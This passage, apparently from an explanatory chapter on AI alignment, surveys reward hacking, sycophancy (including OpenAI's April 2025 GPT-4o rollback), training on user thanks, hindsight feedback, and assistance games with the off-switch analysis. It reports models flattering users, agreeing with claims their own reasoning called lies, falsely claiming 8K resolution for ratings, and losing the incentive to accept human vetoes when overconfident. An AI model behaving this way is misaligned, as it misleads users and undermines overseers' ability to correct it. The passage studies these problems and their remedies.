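where σ is the spread in quality among possible replies, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given request. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer with few comparisons gains nothing by letting the model move further from its starting point, and one who keeps the model close gains nothing from more comparisons.

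Collecting more data also helps little. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 37%. When Aouad and colleagues tested this range, the square root of ln M explained about 95–99% of the variation in the best achievable gold reward. They used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, and they chose among sampled replies instead of training a policy. The formula still fit when noise reversed about a third of the labels. But that noise was random, so it resembles a careless annotator's errors more than a polite one's.

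Collecting fresh ratings between rounds of training may help more. If the constants stay the same each round, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the gain. In the example above, four rounds would add 4.3 to the peak of 3.1. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the improvement shrinks with each round. Raters are also likely to be as polite in the new ratings as they were in the old ones.

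A model can get worse without moving far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run. Over the same steps, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Software often reports KL per word fragment rather than per reply, so this figure may not be comparable with the older curve. Still, a developer who waited for a large divergence would have missed the problem. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. It also wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon.

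### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the difference between what people approve of and what they need in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

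OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

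Giving user ratings more weight in the total reward can lead training to favor flattery over honesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' thumbs-up/down ratings give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.74. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.75. Repeated updates then keep making flattery more likely, unless something such as a KL penalty limits the change.

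Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations and A/B tests with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Although OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy for a while, none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured it. The company released the model on the basis of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

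The A/B tests were poor evidence on this point because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the tests. The testers were the only people in the process who judged the model against a written description of good behaviour rather than by their own enjoyment. Cursor's A/B tests have a similar weakness.

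On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which took effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the old weights, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the fuller account, it also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good, test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

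OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report the weights of the signals or a test that removed one change at a time, so it's uncertain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The A/B results are more informative because they suggest that users liked the model that OpenAI later withdrew for flattering them.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Researchers have since measured sycophancy in many models, and the rate they find depends heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reported that recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI were sycophantic almost 0% of the time on a few short probes, and interpreted this as a sign that the probes have become too easy. On a different test in the same paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 went along with the user's framing in five of ten personal dilemmas.

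*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by making it longer. A language model played a friendly user who held a mistaken belief, never gave it up, and made a new argument for it in every message. Each conversation continued until the tested model asserted the mistaken belief as true or had replied 25 times. Half of the 200 conversations began with a false factual assumption and half with a stereotype.

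| Model | False fact, gave way within 5 replies | Within 25 | Stereotype, gave way within 5 replies | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The columns on false facts include a few cases, between 2% and 8%, in which the model never gave the right answer. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal, held out for eleven replies and then agreed with the user. Its reasoning, which the researchers could read, described the agreement as a lie and included a plan for a correcting note, but the reply left the note out. Among models with readable reasoning, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the analysed replies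 in which they gave way, so ignorance doesn't explain those cases.

Few real people would argue about traffic lights for 25 messages, so the last column isn't an estimate of how often models mislead their users. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts. The rise between 5 and 25 replies is the more useful result because most earlier tests stopped after a few exchanges.

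It's unclear whether newer models are less sycophantic. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that more capable models reversed their stance less often, with rates ranging from 55.7% of topics for Mistral-7B to 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave people more supporting considerations than opposing ones, with no significant trend since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Newer models could reverse their stance less often and still give one-sided encouragement, which users are less likely to notice and mark down.

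These tests measure how a model behaves but don't show why. It might agree too readily because of users' ratings, paid annotators' preferences, or the text it was first trained on.

### Learning from users every night

The GPT-4o update was a single release, whereas Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested an agent that learned from its own work every night for weeks. The agent, a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters, carried out 30 shopping requests a day in a simulated shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts were worth repeating, and the system trained an adapter on them that night. Every morning the agent took an exam of 50 other requests, scored from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases matched them.

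Kongsilp compared four judges and an agent that never trained, with four or five runs of each.

| Who chose the lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome of each purchase | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The agent itself | 27 |
| The agent itself, after hearing the user | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

The user's stated verdict never counted a failure as a success, but the user gave clear praise so rarely that a run yielded at most seven lessons in two weeks. Agents that judged themselves had the opposite problem. They averaged 55 on day 7, nearly as good as agents that learned from true outcomes, but lost about half of that over the next week. Hearing the user before judging themselves didn't prevent the decline. In a longer experiment, agents that did this climbed from 15 to 52 in the first week, lost the whole gain by day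 14, and scored 5 after a year. One agent that learned from true outcomes scored 61 after the same period.

These scores mostly reflect whether the agent buys anything before it runs out of steps. Before training, it did so in only 19% of exam tasks. Two weeks of training on true outcomes raised this to 99%, but the average quality of its purchases hardly changed. In the runs that Kongsilp describes as collapsed, the agent had stopped buying. Such a simple habit may be unusually easy to learn and to lose.

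For a more realistic test, Kongsilp made the simulated user polite and had a separate small model score the user's messages. In one task, the agent was supposed to buy a pair of men's loafers but bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The model gave this message the highest possible score, so the system trained the agent to repeat what it had done. Three of five runs learned from one to three such messages on the first night. The next day those agents scored between 0 and 3, and they never recovered.

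A later version of the reader ignored any message that didn't contain a clear verdict on the result. The share of give-ups and polite complaints that it mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the agents that learned from true outcomes. But the stricter filtering left only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 the same four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, for reasons Kongsilp couldn't determine. The improvement also wasn't tested independently, since Kongsilp wrote the simulated user and the new reader's instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers message.

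A bigger model might not solve the problem. A 32-billion-parameter model, which labelled the small model's training data, classified half of the polite but unhappy messages as approval, even though it had written them itself.

Politeness can at least be detected from the wording, but customers may also sincerely thank an agent that has failed. In a second test, the agent handled customer service for an airline and a retailer. The simulated customers, whom Kongsilp hadn't designed, couldn't see whether the agent had changed the booking or order correctly. One asked the agent to cancel all their flights, thanked it sincerely and left with the task unfinished. The reader understood such messages correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on as lessons were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. Maya's thanks for the coffee subscription would have had the same effect.

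After 30 days of this, a larger agent with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of its exam tasks, down from 23%. Agents that learned from true outcomes also got worse, falling from 23% to 13%, so false thanks can't explain the whole decline. About three quarters of their correct lessons came from the airline, where they already did best, and they got worse elsewhere. With three runs per condition, the difference between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant. The difference was much clearer on airline tasks alone, where the completion rates were 2% and 35%.

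Kongsilp is the study's only author, all of its users were simulated, and its largest agent is tiny by current standards. A stronger model might judge its own work better. The result about customers who can't see the outcome depends least on the agent's size, because no reader can learn from a message what its writer didn't know.

### Feedback after the consequences

An obvious remedy is to ask people again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* did this with a browser extension that collected a rating after a conversation and another when a related event occurred, such as a booking confirmation arriving. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 follow-up ratings. Most changes in their trust ratings were decreases, often because they had checked the answer against another source. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and the study did not train a model on the later ratings.

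Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did train on later judgements, though with simulated consequences. They start from the difference between two ways of valuing an answer, which in simplified form are:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\left[U(s, z)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\left[U(s, z)\right]$$

Here s is the true state of the world, z is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and U is how well things turn out for her. An immediate rating uses b, her beliefs about s, which the assistant has just influenced. A hindsight rating uses P, an estimate of s that doesn't use what the assistant said. Her state of mind still affects the hindsight rating, but only through what she decides to do.

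Suppose Maya wants a pie for six, and the shop's listing doesn't give the size. Half of such pies are big enough. She values a pie that feeds everyone at 1 and a pie that doesn't at −1. She values a lasagne at 0.5, because it certainly feeds six but she likes it less. If the assistant claims that the pie serves six, she believes it and buys the pie. She rates that answer 1 before the meal, but her average rating afterward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know the size, she buys the lasagne and rates the answer 0.5 both before and after the meal. Training on her immediate ratings therefore favors the unsupported claim, even though training on her later ratings would favor the admission.

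The researchers built a larger version of this situation. Only the chatbot could see a table of product features, so a simulated customer had to ask about them. Training the chatbot on the customer's immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction but pushed the value of the purchases below zero. The chatbot learned, for instance, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the customer found out whether the product met the requirement before giving a rating, satisfaction and value both rose.

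They then had 200 people shop with two chatbots, one trained each way. The participants rated the service, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to return the purchase.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
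| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these chatbots by the first row alone would have found no meaningful difference. The study is the best evidence here that training on early approval can lead real people to make worse choices, and that using a later judgement can prevent this. The setting was favourable, however, because the researchers told participants what to want, and a single fact, available within minutes, settled whether they had got it.

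Liang and colleagues argue that simulated consequences work even when the simulation is inaccurate, because the assistant can't raise its score by influencing the simulation. That removes one incentive to mislead, but errors in the simulation can create others. In the pie example, a simulator that put the chance of a big enough pie at 80% would give the false claim a score of 0.6, higher than the lasagne's. A simulator also can't reveal a consequence it has no information about, such as the effect of gluten on Maya.

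Measuring real consequences avoids these errors but takes time. In a loop as fast as Cursor's, a security hole that surfaced after a year would count against a model that nobody uses any more, and many other things would have affected the result by then. Consequences also show only how the chosen option turned out, so Maya learns how the pie went but never how the lasagne would have. The rating she gives in a month is still an opinion, which an agent could learn to influence as it can her first one.

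Hindsight therefore helps most with the ready meals and the coffee subscription, where Maya will later get information that she recognises. It helps less with flattery if she never learns that the advice was bad. It doesn't help with the bread, because she has had years of hindsight and still thinks her stomach aches are normal. An assistant that counts each loaf she keeps as a success has no reason to mention a blood test. It would have a reason only if it treated her ratings as incomplete evidence of what is good for her and weighed them against her complaints about other things.

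## Treating feedback as evidence about the goal

Maya's thanks for the missing cake tin did harm because the system's goal was to get more thanks. An assistant could instead treat her thanks as evidence about whether it had helped, though they are weak evidence if she thanks everybody.

Suppose the assistant has replaced Maya's usual tea with a cheaper brand and initially assigns a 50% probability to her liking it. She sends a thank-you in 95% of weeks if she likes the tea and in 80% if she doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a thank-you raises the probability that she likes it only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. A week without one lowers it from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. A system trained to collect thank-yous would score 1 for a week with a thank-you and 0 for a week without, and could raise its score by writing more charming messages. An assistant scored on whether she likes the tea wouldn't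 benefit from this, because a thank-you for a charming message carries no information about the tea.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out an early version of this idea, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and inferring a reward function that would explain it. For example, a program might use a year of Maya's shopping to estimate how much she cares about price, taste and speed.

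Behaviour alone never settles the answer. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour at all, since no choice is then better than any other. Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick, from the reward functions that fit, one that separated the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Many later methods assume instead that people choose better options more often, but not always:

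$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(R(a;\theta)/\beta\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(R(a';\theta)/\beta\right)}$$

Here θ describes what the person wants and β how erratic she is. If Maya values one loaf 2 points more than another, she picks it 88% of the time at β = 1 and 62% of the time at β = 4, so her choice is weaker evidence of what she wants when she is more erratic. Researchers call this model of choice Boltzmann rationality, and they train RLHF reward models on the same assumption about annotators, with β = 1.

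*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to have a robot learn a person's reward function and adopt it as its own. The first is that a robot that watched someone get coffee every morning would learn to want coffee itself, when it should be making coffee for her. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward for her. The second is that IRL assumes the person acts as efficiently as she would alone. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, which takes longer than just making a cup.

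### A shared reward that only the person knows

Their alternative, now usually called an assistance game, has two players. At the start, a draw from a known distribution fixes the state of the world and θ. The person sees θ, but the assistant doesn't. At each step both players observe the state and act, and the same reward counts for both. Together they try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R\left(s_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{A}; \theta\right)\right]$$

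where a^H is the person's action, a^A is the assistant's, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Maya's thanks don't appear in this sum unless she values giving them. A question can be worth asking, because the answer improves the assistant's later choices, and for the same reason Maya has something to gain from teaching.

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how teaching differs from acting naturally. A person wants paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more than paperclips.

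If she does what is best for her at that moment, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, but the robot infers that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In a game where people teach this way, an assistant would learn the wrong thing if it assumed she made the paperclip because that was best for her at that moment. Maya might likewise delete a bag of coffee she would have drunk, to teach her assistant something.

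To train an assistant on such a game, a developer invents users and writes down what each one wants, so the reward can be calculated exactly. When Maya uses the finished assistant, nobody supplies her θ, so the assistant has to rely on what it learned in training about how people's behaviour reveals their wishes.

### Why an uncertain assistant should accept a veto

Suppose the assistant is considering cancelling Maya's coffee subscription, which she couldn't get again at the same price. The probability that she has finished with coffee is 0.6. Cancelling is worth +10 if she has and −20 if she hasn't. The assistant can cancel at once, drop the idea, or tell Maya and wait for her to allow or veto it.

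- Cancelling at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Dropping the idea is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 if Maya is perfectly informed, because she allows the cancellation when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad.
- If she gets it wrong a quarter of the time, in either direction, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 2.5.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a version of this game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its switch, because it can't achieve the objective after being switched off. A robot that is trying to serve the person but is unsure what she wants has a reason to leave the switch alone. The paper proves that if she always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly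 better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

The veto has value only because Maya's decision depends on what cancelling is worth to her. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1, and dropping the idea would be better. The value also depends on how sure the assistant already is:

| Probability that she has finished with coffee | Cancel at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs a quarter of the time |
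|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |

If Maya errs a quarter of the time, waiting is the best choice when the probability is between 40% and about 86%. Above that, the assistant does better by cancelling without telling her. Bypassing the person is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether the car was doing it.

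### When people are still finding out what they like

An assistance game assumes that the person knows θ. Maya knows she has gone off coffee, but she hasn't yet found out what she would like instead.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how rewarding each one is. In each round she requests an option, and the assistant supplies either that one or another. She then finds out how good the supplied option was, but the assistant sees only her requests.

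Suppose Maya tries mint tea, likes it well enough and keeps ordering it without ever trying rooibos. After 20 orders, the evidence shows only that she finds mint acceptable, but an assistant that assumes she knows her own tastes will treat it as strong evidence that mint is her favourite. Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant which always supplies the most requested option can get permanently stuck on a worse one if the person requests whatever has been best so far. If the person already knows what she likes and only sometimes requests something else by mistake, the same assistant supplies a worse option only a limited number of times on average, however long the interaction lasts.

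They then simulated a person choosing among four options over 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 or 0, with a fixed probability that she had to discover. The table shows how her total reward changed with help from an assistant trained on the correct model of how she learned, and with help from one trained to assume that she already knew the best option and only sometimes chose another by mistake.

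| How the simulated person chose | Right model of her learning | Assumed she already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeated a success, switched after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seemed likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favoured promising options she was unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the mathematical optimum | −0.71 | −1.50 |

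In four of the five cases, the person did worse with an assistant that assumed she already knew what she wanted than with no assistant. The person who switched after every failure gained the most from proper help, although her strategy works badly on its own. Her next request always shows whether the last option succeeded, so the assistant can keep track of the results for her.

In another version, the assistant had to choose in each round between picking an option itself and letting the person pick. It learned to try options for her first, then let her pick and watch what she chose, and finally supply what seemed to be her favourite. The assistant trained to assume she already knew what she liked never tried options for her first. Maya's assistant would suggest a different tea each week until she had tried them all, then give more weight to what she asked for.

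For a person whose needs change, this works better than a fixed list of preferences. Whenever Maya's life changes, she has to relearn some of what suits her, so her first few requests reveal less about what she will settle on. However, the people in Chan and colleagues' study were all simple programs that could tell how good each option had been. Maya can't tell that bread is harming her, even though she can tell whether she likes rooibos.

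To help with the gluten, the assistant would have to offer information rather than a different loaf. The estimates from Tromsø imply that about 1.1% of adults have coeliac disease without knowing it. Leaving aside the cost of the test, mentioning a blood test once is worthwhile even for a customer the assistant knows nothing else about, provided a diagnosis is worth more than about 90 times the annoyance of an irrelevant suggestion. But an assistant that treats Maya's purchases as evidence will reach that conclusion only if the developer has included, among the possibilities it considers, that she keeps buying something that harms her.

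### When the model of the person is wrong

All of these methods rely on a model of how people behave, and a wrong model can do more damage as evidence accumulates. In the cheaper tea example, Maya would thank the assistant in 95% of weeks if she liked the tea and 80% if she disliked it. If the odds that she likes it start even, five thank-yous in a row should raise them to (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 2.4 to 1. But if the assistant wrongly assumes that she would thank it in only 20% of weeks if she disliked the tea, the same five messages raise the odds to (0.95/0.20)^5, or about 2,400 to 1. The assistant becomes almost certain that she likes the tea when she may just be polite, and each further thank-you increases its certainty.

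No current model of human behaviour is quite right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) examined the three models most common in inverse reinforcement learning, including Boltzmann rationality, and noted that real people are much more complicated than any of them. Skalse and Abate (2024) later concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

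*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) also proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. But it identifies conditions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In experiments across several human biases and environments, the inferred reward kept getting more accurate as the model of the person improved. The worst case may therefore not be typical, and work on better models of people should be worthwhile.

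A developer can also make the assistant unsure about the model itself. Suppose the assistant assigns a 90% chance that Maya is blunt and a 10% chance that she thanks people 80% of the time regardless. Five thank-yous then produce odds of about 23 to 1 instead of 2,400 to 1. That is still too confident, but it leaves some room for doubt. This approach helps only with errors the developer thought to include.

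Overconfidence also removes the assistant's reason to accept a veto. When its uncertainty about an action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\pi'(U)\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. As the assistant becomes certain, σ² goes to zero and the first term disappears. The second remains for as long as she might overrule a good action, so Δ turns negative.

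If the assistant is certain, losing the veto does harm only when the assistant is mistaken. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the incentive to follow a shutdown command. He argues for systems that would obey such commands on weaker assumptions, for example if one small, verified module works correctly, even when the rest of the system's beliefs are wrong. He also describes difficulties with simple ways of building such a system.

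An assistant deliberately made less sure than its evidence warrants will keep asking about things it ought to know, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Their proof also assumes that the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. An assistant with another source might look up the answer there and decide without her. The off-switch argument therefore gives an assistant a reason to defer while it is still learning and Maya is its best source, but does not guarantee that it will defer after that.

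### From a handful of goals to 10^400

Assistance games are also hard to compute, because the assistant has to consider everything the person might want and how each possible question or action would change its estimate. Even a single action is complicated to interpret because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what the assistant should infer from it depends on the person's whole policy. For example, the assistant can learn from Maya's deletion of the coffee only by comparing it with what she would have done if she still liked it.

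Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the two-player game to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, because an optimal assistant needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) then reduced the computation needed to solve that problem by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. Experiments still used fewer than 20 possible goals.

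*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) went much further, with an assistant that helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the blueprint. The building site is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid of blocks, with more than 10^400 possible blueprints. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either player earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

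A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. It trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action from what has happened so far. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, then uses those predictions to compare the assistant's possible actions. With this method, the assistant built 27% of the house, and a simulated builder needed 158 actions instead of 200.

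The quality of the assistant also depended on which simulated builder it trained with. Simulated builders trained only to build efficiently worked much faster than people and predicted human actions poorly. The best assistants trained with a builder that combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues used that builder to compare their assistant with one trained to imitate a human expert, then tested both with real players.

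| Assistant | Actions the simulated builder needed | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness according to real players (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of a human expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After it built a wall too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it treated the correction as evidence about the whole wall and removed the other extra blocks.

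The result shows that an assistant can act usefully on an enormous range of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full RLHF system, which they considered hard to apply to the game, so the result doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF. The game also avoids the worst problems with Maya's feedback, because the players could see the blueprint. They knew exactly what they wanted and could tell at once whether a block was right.

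Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the method might apply to language models. One model would play a person with a task, the assistant would talk to it, and another model would score the result against a description of the task. Because that description would specify what the simulated person wanted, fooling them wouldn't raise the assistant's score. But the assistant would still be learning to understand simulated people, who explain themselves better than real people do.

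*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system that works with current models and keeps a list of possible goals in ordinary language. When a shopper who asked for cake ingredients adds that the cake is for 12 people and must not contain dairy, a language model proposes new sets of goals, removes unlikely ones and compares the rest in pairs. The agent acts on sets that win often enough and can ask about the others. Ma and colleagues report that this served simulated users better than agents without a list of goals in grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, though they don't claim that its choices are optimal.

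In most of these tests, the assistant trains with the same kind of person it will later serve. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to the question of when a language-model agent should ask for clarification. It deliberately gives the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user the assistant meets, which is a fairer test because no developer will have an exact model of Maya.

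### The assumption that the reward stays fixed

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static, and most later work keeps that assumption. The Minecraft blueprint stays the same during the build, and in the assistive bandit, the person learns about rewards that stay fixed. Under that assumption, a correction can mean only that the assistant misunderstood, or that the person made a mistake or learned something.

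If Maya's tastes really change, an assistant built on this assumption pools her old and new behaviour as evidence about one unchanging θ. It has the same problem as the assistant that needed 101 refusals to outweigh 100 acceptances. The problem may be even worse if the assistant has become confident enough to stop asking.

Some recent work relaxes the assumption. Ma and colleagues let the set of goals grow, shrink and change during a conversation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the person's hidden preference a separate value in every round. However, its assistant sees the true reward after each round, which isn't possible for something like Maya's health. Letting θ change also means that if Maya came to like tea because it was at the top of the list for six months, the assistant needs some way to decide which θ to serve, and better inference can't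 solve that problem.

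## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues begin with the case of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget all that and order her some fast food. The assistant knows that her preferences have changed because she has told it, but it still has to decide whether to follow her earlier instructions or her new ones.

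Alice's earlier preference has a good claim to count because she anticipated the later one. Her instruction to refuse future requests only matters once she makes one, so an assistant that gives in as soon as she asks has never followed it. The economist Robert Strotz pointed out in 1955 that people who know they will stray from their plans can bind themselves in advance, much as someone might give a friend her car keys before a party. Alice gave the instruction with her health in mind, and she may be withdrawing it only because she is hungry. The results will also affect her when she is older.

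Later Alice can answer that it is her dinner and her body. She knows everything earlier Alice knew, as well as what months of the diet have been like. Perhaps her doctor has given her the all-clear, or she has decided that she would rather enjoy her food than live as long as possible. She could sack a human dietitian, but if her old instruction to the agent still binds her, she has no way out of it, because nobody can go back and ask earlier Alice to release her.

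Waiting a day before ordering would partly respect both, since a considered decision usually outlasts hunger. Waiting wouldn't help in the harder version of the story, where a developer has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant eases her into a routine of unhealthy food. She ends up truly satisfied and approves of what it did, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

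### A reward function for every state of mind

Carroll and colleagues' model of a changing person, in which each state of mind has its own reward function, extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of the problems that reinforcement learning solves. They call it a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

S is the set of states of the world and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in, and θ is one of them (not a model's weights, which are also often written θ). T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads from s and θ to s′ and θ′, so an action can change Alice as well as the contents of her fridge. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in state of mind θ gives to the step from s to s′ through action a. She can also score steps that happen when she is in a different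 state of mind, as Alice did when she disapproved of a burger before she came to want it.

A policy is optimal with respect to a state of mind θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when every step is scored by the person's preferences in θ. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every state of mind the person could reach. Changing tastes don't always create this ambiguity. If Maya's taste changes between coffee and tea, but in both states of mind she wants to get whichever drink she likes at the time, a policy that follows her taste is optimal with respect to both. Alice's case is ambiguous because she judges the same burger differently in her two states of mind.

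Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would infer from her at that moment, so it reflects her hunger, tiredness and false beliefs as well as her preferences. They doubt that losing interest in breakfast after eating it should count as a change in what a person wants, but current methods can't reliably distinguish a change in hunger from a change in preferences.

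If θ is treated as part of the state, one ordinary reward function could handle it, but that function would still have to score each step from somebody's point of view. Using the point of view Alice has at the time seems natural, but that already assumes an answer to which Alice counts. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a developer has chosen how to score whole histories, an ordinary MDP that keeps the history in its state can represent the choice. Developers can therefore use standard reinforcement learning to pursue any answer, but they have to choose the answer themselves.

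### When changing the person pays

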